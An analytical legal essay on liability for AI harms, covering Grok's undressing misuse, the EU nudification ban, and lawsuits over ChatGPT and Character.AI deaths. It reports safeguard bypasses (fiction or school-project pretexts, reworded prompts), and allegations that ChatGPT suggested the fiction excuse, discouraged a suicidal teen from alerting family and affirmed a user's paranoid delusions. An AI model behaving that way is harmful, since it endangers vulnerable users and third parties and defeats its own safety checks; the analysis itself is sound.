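Euronews (2026) reports that apps that undress people in photographs first became popular in 2017, and that deepfake pornography apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times worldwide by 2026. These downloads show that the demand was publicly known, although they do not measure use, since one person may try several apps. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that non-consensual intimate images are the most widespread use of deepfake technology. A company launching a photo editor for the general public in 2025 could easily have predicted this misuse.

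There were also warnings about Grok itself. In May 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that users were asking Grok on X to remove women's clothes and getting pictures of the women in underwear or bikinis. In August, after xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked US authorities to investigate. The editing button, which made the same misuse easier, came months later.

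Users only had to type a short, plain request, which takes less effort than hanging something over Tesla's cabin camera or copying a jailbreak. The requests were public, so onlookers learned from them how to make their own, much as viewers did from the car-theft videos. xAI could read the requests on its own social network, next to the pictures its system had produced, whereas most chatbot developers have to search private logs to find out what people are doing.

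On the questions courts have asked about other products, this is a far easier case than the fertiliser bombs or even the Snapchat crashes. Notice, likelihood and ease of prevention all weigh against the company, and a setting called "spicy" makes it hard to argue that it did nothing to encourage sexual images. A defendant could still dispute whether it should have expected so many images. Under the reasoning in *Moran v. Faberge*, the number would probably not matter, because the same filter against undressing strangers would be the precaution for a hundred images or a million.

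### Restrictions, and what tests found afterwards

In early January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X said that it removed illegal material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police. This is fair as a statement about the users, many of whom broke the law, but less convincing as an account of the company's role. X only hosts the images that people upload, whereas Grok made these images and published them from its own account.

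The company's next steps suggest it could do more than punish users. On 9 January it let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account on X, but people could still use Grok's separate app and website without paying. Requiring a subscription makes users easier to identify but doesn't change what the system will produce. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

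That restriction did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant, according to Politico reporting summarised in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, noted reports that on 15 January people across Europe could still make bikini pictures of real people.

Reuters ran a more systematic test later that month. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of the first 55 prompts and 29 of 43 in a second round. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta all refused the same or very similar prompts. The sample is small and the prompts were deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. But the rivals'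 refusals are direct evidence that a safer design was feasible at the time.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the January restrictions were circulating openly, so by then the company had reason to expect circumvention.

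### Investigations and lawsuits

The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still described the case as a test of whether the Commission can enforce that law. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also opened an investigation in January, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images.

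Private lawsuits followed. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexual images that Grok made of her, some based on a photograph of her at 14. A woman from South Carolina filed a proposed class action in California. Both women challenge Grok's design, the kind of claim that survived in *Lemmon v. Snap*. According to Clubic, when SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it gave investors an estimate of more than €460 million for legal risks connected with Grok, though the estimate is not an admission of fault.

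The DSA covers Grok because Grok is part of X, a very large platform. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA does not cover most standalone undressing apps. The EU needed a rule about the tools themselves to cover those apps.

### What the EU ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adds two prohibitions to the AI Act's list of banned practices (Article 5), which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material that depicts no real child. Violating either prohibition can lead to a fine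 of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The recitals in the regulation's preamble set out the limits in detail. Recitals do not bind anyone on their own, but courts and authorities read the articles in their light, as the website that reproduces *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. Applied to images of adults, they give these results:

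| Image made without the person's consent | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clothed woman edited to look naked | Yes | It realistically shows her intimate parts |
| The same woman in an ordinary bikini | No | Her intimate parts stay hidden |
| The same woman in a bikini that exposes her buttocks | Yes | Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts |
| A real nude photograph with a new background | No | The edit does not expose more of her |
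| A real topless photograph edited to full nudity | Yes | The edit exposes more of her |
| An obvious cartoon of a real person naked | No | It is not realistic |

As the second row shows, the ban does not cover ordinary bikini pictures, even though putting women in bikinis was the typical request in the Grok trend that provoked it. Lawmakers had a reason for this limit, since a rule against revealing clothes would also affect shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually. But a provider could comply fully with the ban and still run a service that humiliates people much as Grok did in January, though victims may still have claims under privacy or criminal law.

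### When a provider breaks the ban

A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the ban if it offers a system that has another purpose but can make the material, provided that three conditions are all met.

**The outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.** Under the article, authorities are to consider the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and the functions it offers users. Foreseeability works much as it does in the Act's general definition of misuse. Reproducibility is an extra requirement, presumably meant to protect a provider whose system once produced a result that nobody could repeat. It should not protect a provider whose safeguards fail at random, since a user can keep trying until a request gets through.

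The user does not need to make a significant technical modification. Rewording a request does not modify the system, while rebuilding the model is probably a significant modification. The regulation does not define "significant", so many cases between these two are unclear.

**The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.** The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. The recitals list examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

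"Reliably prevent" sounds stricter than "sufficiently reduce", and providers will prefer the second phrase. The two are compatible if "reliably" describes how a safeguard performs across many attempts, not a guarantee that it never fails. The reference to the state of the art may matter more in practice. A provider will have trouble calling its safeguards adequate if its system grants a request that several competitors' systems refuse. An authority would want evidence like Reuters' comparison of Grok with its rivals.

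The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). Until the final version appears, the recitals are the firmest guide to what counts as adequate, and they set no numerical threshold. A provider therefore can't know whether stopping 99% of attempts is enough, but it can keep records of what it tested, what it found and how quickly it fixed the problem.

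Testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children poses a particular problem, because a successful test creates the forbidden material. The regulation makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers people who had a legitimate reason, and the recitals give safety testing as an example. A provider still has to check that its own country's law allows the test.

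The rule for use is narrower. It prohibits a deployer from using a system for the purpose of making the material, but does not cover accidents or the lawful use of a poorly protected tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. That seems too broad, because a private person is not a deployer. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a nude image of a classmate would fall under criminal law instead.

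### How lawmakers arrived at this wording

The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, made in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, contained no ban of this kind. On 15 January 2026, at the height of the Grok scandal, 57 members of the European Parliament from the centre-right to the far left called for one (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026). In March, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each added a ban to their negotiating positions.

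General-purpose tools were the hard case for a ban. Banning only systems *intended* for undressing people would have missed Grok, whose owner could say that it was for answering questions and editing pictures, while banning every system *capable* of it would have covered most good image generators. Parliament's March position dealt with this by exempting systems whose safety measures effectively prevented users from making such images. Because this wording emphasized results, a general-purpose tool with serious but imperfect filters might have lost its exemption after a few failures.

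The two sides reached a provisional deal on 7 May. It covered systems sold to make the content and systems sold without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The adopted article keeps both categories and defines the second in much more detail. The requirements of foreseeability, reproducibility and limited technical modification help providers of general tools, because an authority has to establish that each is met. But providers must also correct reported misuse, so one that launched with good filters can still break the rule by ignoring later reports that users are bypassing them.

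The recitals add that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* had called for a ban on AI that "can be used" to create sexual deepfakes, and its examples included general software such as face-swapping apps. Lawmakers based the ban on safeguards rather than capability. This leaves useful editors on the market, but every contested case will involve an argument about whether the safeguards were adequate.

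### Three products

**A dedicated undressing app** is the simplest case. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes how users of such a service sign up with an email address, get the first few pictures free and upload an ordinary portrait. The app's purpose is plain, so the ban applies without any debate about whether the misuse was foreseeable. The provider can avoid the ban only if the person depicted consents, and the recitals require a system intended for intimate images to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating that consent. A box in which the user ticks "I have permission" would hardly meet that standard, because the person in the picture never sees it.

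Euronews notes that some providers market these apps as "AI art" or entertainment. If a provider hides its purpose this way, an authority can use the second branch and ask what the app does with a photograph of a clothed person.

Whether a general image editor with filters should be illegal depends on how good the filters are. Suppose an editor blocks the words "naked" and "undress" but accepts a request to make a woman's dress transparent. A list of banned words is probably inadequate, because people will obviously try other words and anyone can repeat the trick without modifying the software. A better editor also checks the finished picture, since exposed skin looks the same however the user phrased the request. If the provider tests the editor against common tricks and closes the gaps that people report, an occasional failure should not make the whole product illegal.

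Preventing sexual images of real people is an easier design problem than medical advice, because few people have a good reason to create a realistic nude from a stranger's holiday photo. Under the risk-utility test, the burden of refusing would be small, though artists, doctors and consenting adults also use image tools. A filter that blocked all nudity would block their legitimate uses too, and the ban does not require one.

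**An open model that a user has retrained** is the hardest case of the three. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see requests or install a new filter. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover the practices banned in Article 5. A developer that publishes only the model might argue that it is not yet a "system" because it lacks an interface, but the recitals expressly mention open-source releases in discussing which corrections are reasonable.

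Suppose a developer removes sexual images from a model's training data, and a user then retrains the model on thousands of pornographic pictures. That looks like a significant modification, so the developer has a strong defence, but the user does not if they offer the result commercially as an undressing tool. If the same user then uploads a small add-on file, anyone can give their own copy of the model the new ability in a minute. The first modification took skill, while later users only have to download a file. The regulation does not settle whether the first user's effort counts or the typical user's. Judging by the typical user makes more sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but it would expose developers to liability for add-ons they have never seen.

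People often don't need to retrain an image generator to make sexual images of real people. In July 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) described a European watchdog's tests of tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Seven of nine leading image tools there undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt, with no technical modification, though nine is a small sample. Only 3% of tools had any moderation.

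### Too far, or not far enough

The ban arguably reaches too far because it is vague. Almost any capable image generator can foreseeably produce nudes of real people, so in practice a general tool's legality depends on whether an authority finds its safeguards "reasonable and adequate". A cautious company might block lawful nudity, or stop editing photographs of people altogether, to avoid a fine of 7% of its turnover. According to the recitals, the ban is closely tailored because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and excludes consensual material. These limits address concerns about what is forbidden better than concerns about how much prevention is enough.

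Others doubt that a new rule was the priority. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it has, and argues that the DSA's risk-management duties should have helped prevent the Grok scandal. This argument is persuasive for Grok, but less so for small undressing sites, because the DSA's strictest duties do not apply to them.

The ban looks weakest against those sites. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest were still online on the day the ban took effect, and that most of the biggest remained accessible in at least two EU countries. Millions of people in the EU still visit them. One day is too early to judge enforcement, but a fine does little to deter an operator whom nobody can find. National authorities are the main enforcers. However, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider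 also built the underlying model, and the Commission has similar powers over AI embedded in very large platforms, so the Commission would handle a case about Grok.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that the rules should reach further along the supply chain. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They linked 50 members to such content, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. That count includes members whose names were merely used to attract visitors to a page. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

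Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to an undressing app beside the politician's biography or portrait. These sites generate nothing themselves, so the text of the ban does not obviously cover them. Shultz and colleagues would have the ban cover both these sites and the misuse of open models, and would require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. The Commission made a start under the DSA on the day the ban began, when it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how undressing apps reach people through their services and what they have done to stop it.

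Britain applies criminal law to the people who make these tools as well as those who use them. In October 2026 the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new offences that cover the tools. Prosecutors can charge individuals who have no turnover to fine, but they have to find them first.

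## Weighing the user's own rule-breaking

People who used Grok to undress strangers in images broke the rules and hurt others. In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, the user who broke the rules is often the one who was harmed, so the developer can argue that the user caused the harm himself. OpenAI makes this argument about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. A user's rule-breaking can reduce the damages a developer owes, but it is a weak argument for owing nothing if the developer should have expected it.

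### How the misuse defence works

A developer that raises the misuse defence argues that the user's improper conduct, not the product, legally caused the injury. This defence is hard to win outright in California, where the standard jury instruction requires the developer to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If the developer should have foreseen the misuse, this version of the defence fails even if the user broke many rules.

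The user's conduct can still reduce the damages through comparative fault. California's Supreme Court extended comparative fault to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a case about a driver who died when a crash threw him from his car. He had allegedly been drinking and was not wearing a seat belt. Suppose that a jury values a family's loss at $10 million and puts 30% of the blame on the person who died. The developer then owes

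$10 million × (1 − 0.30) = $7 million

If the jury put 60% of the blame on him, the developer would owe $4 million in California, where people can recover something however large their own share of the blame. In Florida the family would probably get nothing, because a 2023 law generally bars compensation for anyone more than half to blame for their own injury. That law was not an obstacle for the victims in *Benavides v. Tesla*, because the jury blamed the driver and not them.

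Suicide makes causation harder to prove because American courts traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that broke the link between someone else's carelessness and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court recognised an exception for cases where the defendant's wrong had left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to professional help. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those counsellors, since people confided in both and neither was a licensed therapist. But *Nally* concerned a failure to get someone help, whereas Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT actively helped their son to die.

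OpenAI's answer to the Raine lawsuit leaves room for both a complete and a partial defence. The company attributes the harm, "in whole or in part", to Raine's conduct, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes its description of that conduct: "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Only "unforeseeable use" could clear OpenAI completely under the California instruction, because a use can be unauthorised, unintended and improper but still foreseeable. US defendants usually list every defence they might need, because they risk losing any they leave out, so the wording is weak evidence of which argument OpenAI would rely on at trial.

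### What terms of use can and cannot do

Terms of use let a developer suspend an account, and they can help show that a user knew the developer forbade something. They are a much weaker answer to a claim about design, because a safe design has to account for people who ignore the terms. OpenAI relies on several of its own terms, including that users under 18 need a parent's permission and that nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes another, that users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations".

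OpenAI also cites a help-page warning that users should check ChatGPT's answers before relying on them. That warning is about mistakes, so it hardly addresses the Raine family's complaint that ChatGPT gave their son encouragement and usable information.

Terms of use are an especially weak defense when the user is a minor. California lets people under 18 cancel most of their contracts, and a jury deciding whether a 16-year-old was careless would compare him with a careful 16-year-old, not with an adult. The rule requiring parental permission would help OpenAI more if the company had checked for it. A teenager can break such a rule by signing up without permission, so on its own the rule mostly shows that the developer expected teenagers to try. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age, although that record would not show whether they had given permission.

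A ban on self-harm is unlikely to restrain **a user in crisis**, because the threat of losing an account does not deter someone who does not expect to live. The ban is more useful as an instruction to the company's engineers, since a system should not assist with a use that its developer forbids. Like Snap's warning to drivers, it also suggests that the developer foresaw the use. Under comparative fault, courts may still assign a larger share of fault to an adult in crisis than to a child, because they disagree about how much allowance to make for an adult's mental illness.

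An injured third party never agreed to the developer's terms, so the terms cannot take away that person's claim. Even against users, a court may not enforce a clause limiting the developer's liability. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, a commentary by a frequent critic of US injury law, suggests that a judge in the Raine case could strike down the liability shield in OpenAI's terms, which would affect similar clauses across the software industry.

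### The Raine family's case

Raine's parents allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about his distress by late autumn. Over the following months, they allege, ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him in detail, kept talking with him after he reported several attempts, and offered to help him write a note to his family. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign that someone would find in time to stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave one.

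That last allegation may matter most for causation. OpenAI could argue that Raine would have found information about suicide elsewhere. It could less easily argue that discouraging him from alerting his family made no difference, because they were the people best placed to intervene.

His parents also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing stopped the conversations or alerted anyone. Tesla had a similar record of George McGee's repeated lapses. The flags suggest that OpenAI had the means to notice a pattern, though they don't show that any employee knew about Raine. The same evidence shows the limits of automated detection. The complaint cites an accuracy of up to 99.8% for OpenAI's detection tool, yet a photograph Raine sent on the last night, which should have caused alarm, scored 0% for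 self-harm risk.

The family's main claim about the design is that OpenAI weakened its safeguards twice. From July 2022, the company's guidelines listed self-harm among the content ChatGPT should refuse to produce. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Raine used, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with its Model Spec, a rulebook for how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was supposed to give people a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

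The documents Edelson PC quotes support a narrower claim than the firm makes. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", which does not obviously include a teenager describing his own despair. The later rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. None of the versions, as written, allowed the help that Raine's parents describe, so the model may have broken OpenAI's rules instead of following bad ones.

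OpenAI could still be liable for that, because it would count as a malfunction under Mark Geistfeld's reading of the Third Restatement. The family can also argue that the rules contributed to the failure. They allege that OpenAI told the model to assume good intentions and not to ask users to clarify theirs, which would have made it harder for the model to tell a suicidal question from an innocent one.

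The family points to ChatGPT's firm refusals of requests for copyrighted books as an example of a safer alternative. Those refusals show that OpenAI could block a category of request, but a request for the full text of a named book is easier to recognise than a suicidal question phrased as curiosity. That difference matters much less if Raine repeatedly told ChatGPT what he intended, as his parents allege. The family also wants the court to order refusals that nobody can get around. No developer can promise that, but developers can block well-known, easy workarounds.

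Finally, the family criticises OpenAI's testing. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with one request at a time, the model scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. The score fell to 73.5% in conversations with several turns, according to Edelson PC's reading of a document that OpenAI published in August 2025. The lower score is good evidence that a more realistic test would have exposed the weakness, but it does not show that OpenAI had run such a test while Raine was alive. To win on failure to warn, his parents need to show that the company knew of the danger or could have known of it by then.

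### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a "full reading" of Raine's chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company added that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used it.

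The referrals are real evidence in OpenAI's favour, if the transcripts confirm them. They would show that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him, and a jury could conclude that he had many chances to get help. But the family counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT. If both counts are right, there was about one referral for every 13 mentions:

1,275 ÷ 100 ≈ 13

This ratio is crude, because one message can contain several mentions. ChatGPT's messages after each referral matter more. A hotline number does little to make up for dangerous help in the next message. Each referral also suggests that the system had detected the risk.

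The two sides largely agree about Raine's earlier risk factors. The family's own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His history does not by itself defeat their claim, because US law generally holds a defendant responsible for the harm it causes even if the injured person was already vulnerable.

The history would help OpenAI more if the company could show that he would have died even without ChatGPT. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, according to Edelson PC. This could be because the chatbot made him worse, or because he was getting worse for other reasons and turned to it more often. Medical records and the accounts of people who knew him may help a jury more than the message counts.

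OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and later reported that the family wanted to keep only some of them out of the public record. The objection is partly fair, because a complaint is one side's account. A commentary in Hyperdimensional noted that the original complaint hardly mentioned any attempts by ChatGPT to get Raine to seek help, and correctly predicted that there had been many. It still judged that the alleged facts looked bad for OpenAI.

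### When the chatbot suggests the way round its own rules

OpenAI accuses Raine of getting around its safeguards, and Hyperdimensional likewise concluded from the first complaint that he "routinely jailbroke the model" by claiming to be writing fiction. The amended complaint gives a different account of how this began. It alleges that in March 2025, after Raine asked a question about suicide, ChatGPT told him that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, ChatGPT first resisted and offered crisis resources, but it answered after he said he was building a character.

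If that account is accurate, Raine did something to get past a refusal, and a jury could assign him some of the blame for it. But OpenAI could hardly call this an unforeseeable misuse, because ChatGPT had suggested the same excuse shortly before. Similarly, a shop assistant might refuse to sell alcohol to a teenager but mention that he could sell it if it were for the boy's father. If the boy then says it is for his father, he has lied, but the shop can't claim that the lie was unforeseeable.

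Who suggested the excuse matters much less if it was easy to think of. In tests that Fortune (2025) described, researchers from the Centre for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. It usually warned them first, then gave detailed answers once they claimed the information was for a presentation or a school project. The centre published these results after Raine's death, so they could not have alerted OpenAI in time to protect him, but fiction was already a well-known pretext.

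Information the system already has about the user should count too. A stranger who opens a new chat and asks for help with a dark scene in a novel is probably writing a novel. But Raine had allegedly been telling ChatGPT about his own suicidal thoughts for months, and its memory feature carried details from one conversation to the next. Accepting that he was building a character meant failing to use that information. A developer could object that remembering and analysing such disclosures invades users' privacy. This is a serious objection to building a memory feature, but it is weaker when a company already uses one to make conversations more personal.

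The bypass argument also does not address part of the case. By the family's account, Raine did not claim to be writing fiction in his last conversation, and ChatGPT said it understood what he was asking and continued to help. If the transcripts bear this out, OpenAI cannot explain those answers by saying that he deceived ChatGPT. If they show instead that he spent months inventing new pretexts to defeat repeated refusals, a jury might reasonably give him a larger share of the blame, although his age and condition would still count in his favour. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, made a stronger claim, telling reporters that Raine had been "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

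### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Three months before the Raines sued, a federal judge in Florida allowed a similar lawsuit to go ahead. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 at 14, after about ten months of using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that its chatbots posed as real people, including a lover, and that his mental health declined soon after he started using it. She sued the app's owner, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

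The misuse defence is weaker for an app like Character.AI, which was designed to let people form attachments to characters. Raine turned a study tool into a confidant, but a user who becomes attached to a Character.AI character is using the app as its developer intended.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected the defendants' argument that an app is not a product, as reported in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). She held that the app counts as a product for claims about its defects, which she distinguished from the "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the conversations that allegedly harmed Setzer were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A missing age check would fall under design, while an opinion that a character expresses would be an idea. The line is harder to draw when a developer trains a model to be affectionate,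 because that design choice shows up only in the words the model produces.

Conway based the duty of care on foreseeable risk. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew about the dangers. By releasing the app, Conway wrote, they "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control. Under this reasoning, the duty arises from releasing the product, so a developer can owe it without having a special relationship with the user, like a therapist's with a patient. Conway also let the claims against Google continue, partly because Google had allegedly helped to build its models into the app. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not alleged sufficiently outrageous conduct.

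Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, so her ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. No jury decided those questions either, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, without publishing the terms. Other families can cite her order in support of their claims, but other courts do not have to follow it. The California state court handling a large group of social media cases had already taken a different view. It ruled that the platforms were not "products" for product liability claims, but it let negligence claims proceed. If California judges see ChatGPT the same way, the Raine family could lose its strict liability claims and still have a case.

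### When the victim never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at the home they shared in Connecticut, and then killed himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court in December 2025. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued the company in federal court later that month. Both allege that ChatGPT confirmed and expanded Soelberg's paranoid delusions over months of conversation, including the belief that his mother was spying on him.

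Adams never agreed to any terms of use, and no one has suggested that she misused ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't reduce what it owes her estate by blaming her. It could still blame her son, either by arguing that the killing was a crime that broke the chain of causation or by asking a jury to assign him most of the responsibility. Her estate can answer the causation argument as the cities answered Kia and Hyundai, but only if OpenAI should have foreseen that a chatbot that agrees with paranoid beliefs could endanger the people those beliefs are about.

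Soelberg's estate, unlike his mother's, has to deal with his own conduct. A jury may see him as someone whose illness the product worsened, but it may also be reluctant to award money for the death of a man who had just killed his mother.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's case or pause it until the state case ended. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in spring 2026, as reported in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. A defect that encourages self-harm is not necessarily the same as one that encourages harm to others, and OpenAI may have known about one risk but not the other. The ruling was procedural and did not decide fault, but the distinction will matter in later cases. There is plenty of evidence that suicidal people confide in ChatGPT, but it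 does not by itself show that OpenAI should have expected a murder.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Claims by people who never used a product also have limits. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health. Adams's estate is in a stronger position because she died, whereas the districts were institutions suing over harm to their students.

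### Speech and Section 230

AI developers have two further defences that do not depend on what the user did. One relies on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway was not prepared to accept, at that early stage, that the output was speech. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, summarised the ruling as finding that the outputs are not protected speech because no human intended to express anything by them. This overstates the ruling, which left the question open. A developer could still argue that its engineers express a view when they decide how a model should answer.

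The other defence is Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for other people's posts. OpenAI raised it in its answer to the Raines, according to Particle.news' summary, *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, which also lists comparative fault among the company's defences. Section 230 fits a chatbot badly because ChatGPT writes its own answers. OpenAI might reply that the model learned from other people's writing, or that the user's requests shaped the answer. Neither reply seems strong, since an author is responsible for a book even if he learned from other books and took suggestions from a reader.

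Most of the relevant rulings come from social media cases. In the California social media litigation, the court allowed negligence claims to continue because Section 230 did not bar some of the families' theories (*Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike*, 2024). In November 2025, a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defence and sent three of the cases to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025).

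Arnold & Porter cautions that such rulings narrow the immunity defences without ending them, and that companies can still dispute duty, injury and causation. It cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court in New York dismissed claims about gambling addiction because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. That requirement would not help OpenAI in a case about a death, but it could hinder claims by people who say a chatbot left them deluded or dependent.

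### The coordinated cases in California

The Raine and Adams cases are now part of a larger proceeding. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy approved a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits filed against OpenAI around California, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). At least six concern deaths, and the other plaintiffs include people who say ChatGPT harmed them personally. The state's Judicial Council then placed the cases in San Francisco under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431, as Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports.

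Coordination puts the cases before one judge for shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product and which internal documents OpenAI must hand over, but doesn't merge them into one claim. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and the executor of Adams's estate opposed it. The order may help to explain why, because it paused all the cases until a new judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The Raines had sued months before most of the other plaintiffs and had more to lose from a delay.

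The lawyers who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case. A single ruling on Section 230 could settle that issue in all of them, but misuse has to be judged person by person. The rule about parental permission does not apply to adults, and a claim that someone bypassed the safeguards depends on what that person typed. Even if the families win every shared question, juries could assign very different shares of blame from case to case.

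The proceeding is likely to grow. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and that Tech Justice Law expects them to join the proceeding. The organisation had already helped to file a dozen others in California's state courts.

### Florida and eight more states

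State governments are suing OpenAI on grounds that make the user's conduct less important. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses the company of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. It alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing about the dangers. It also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

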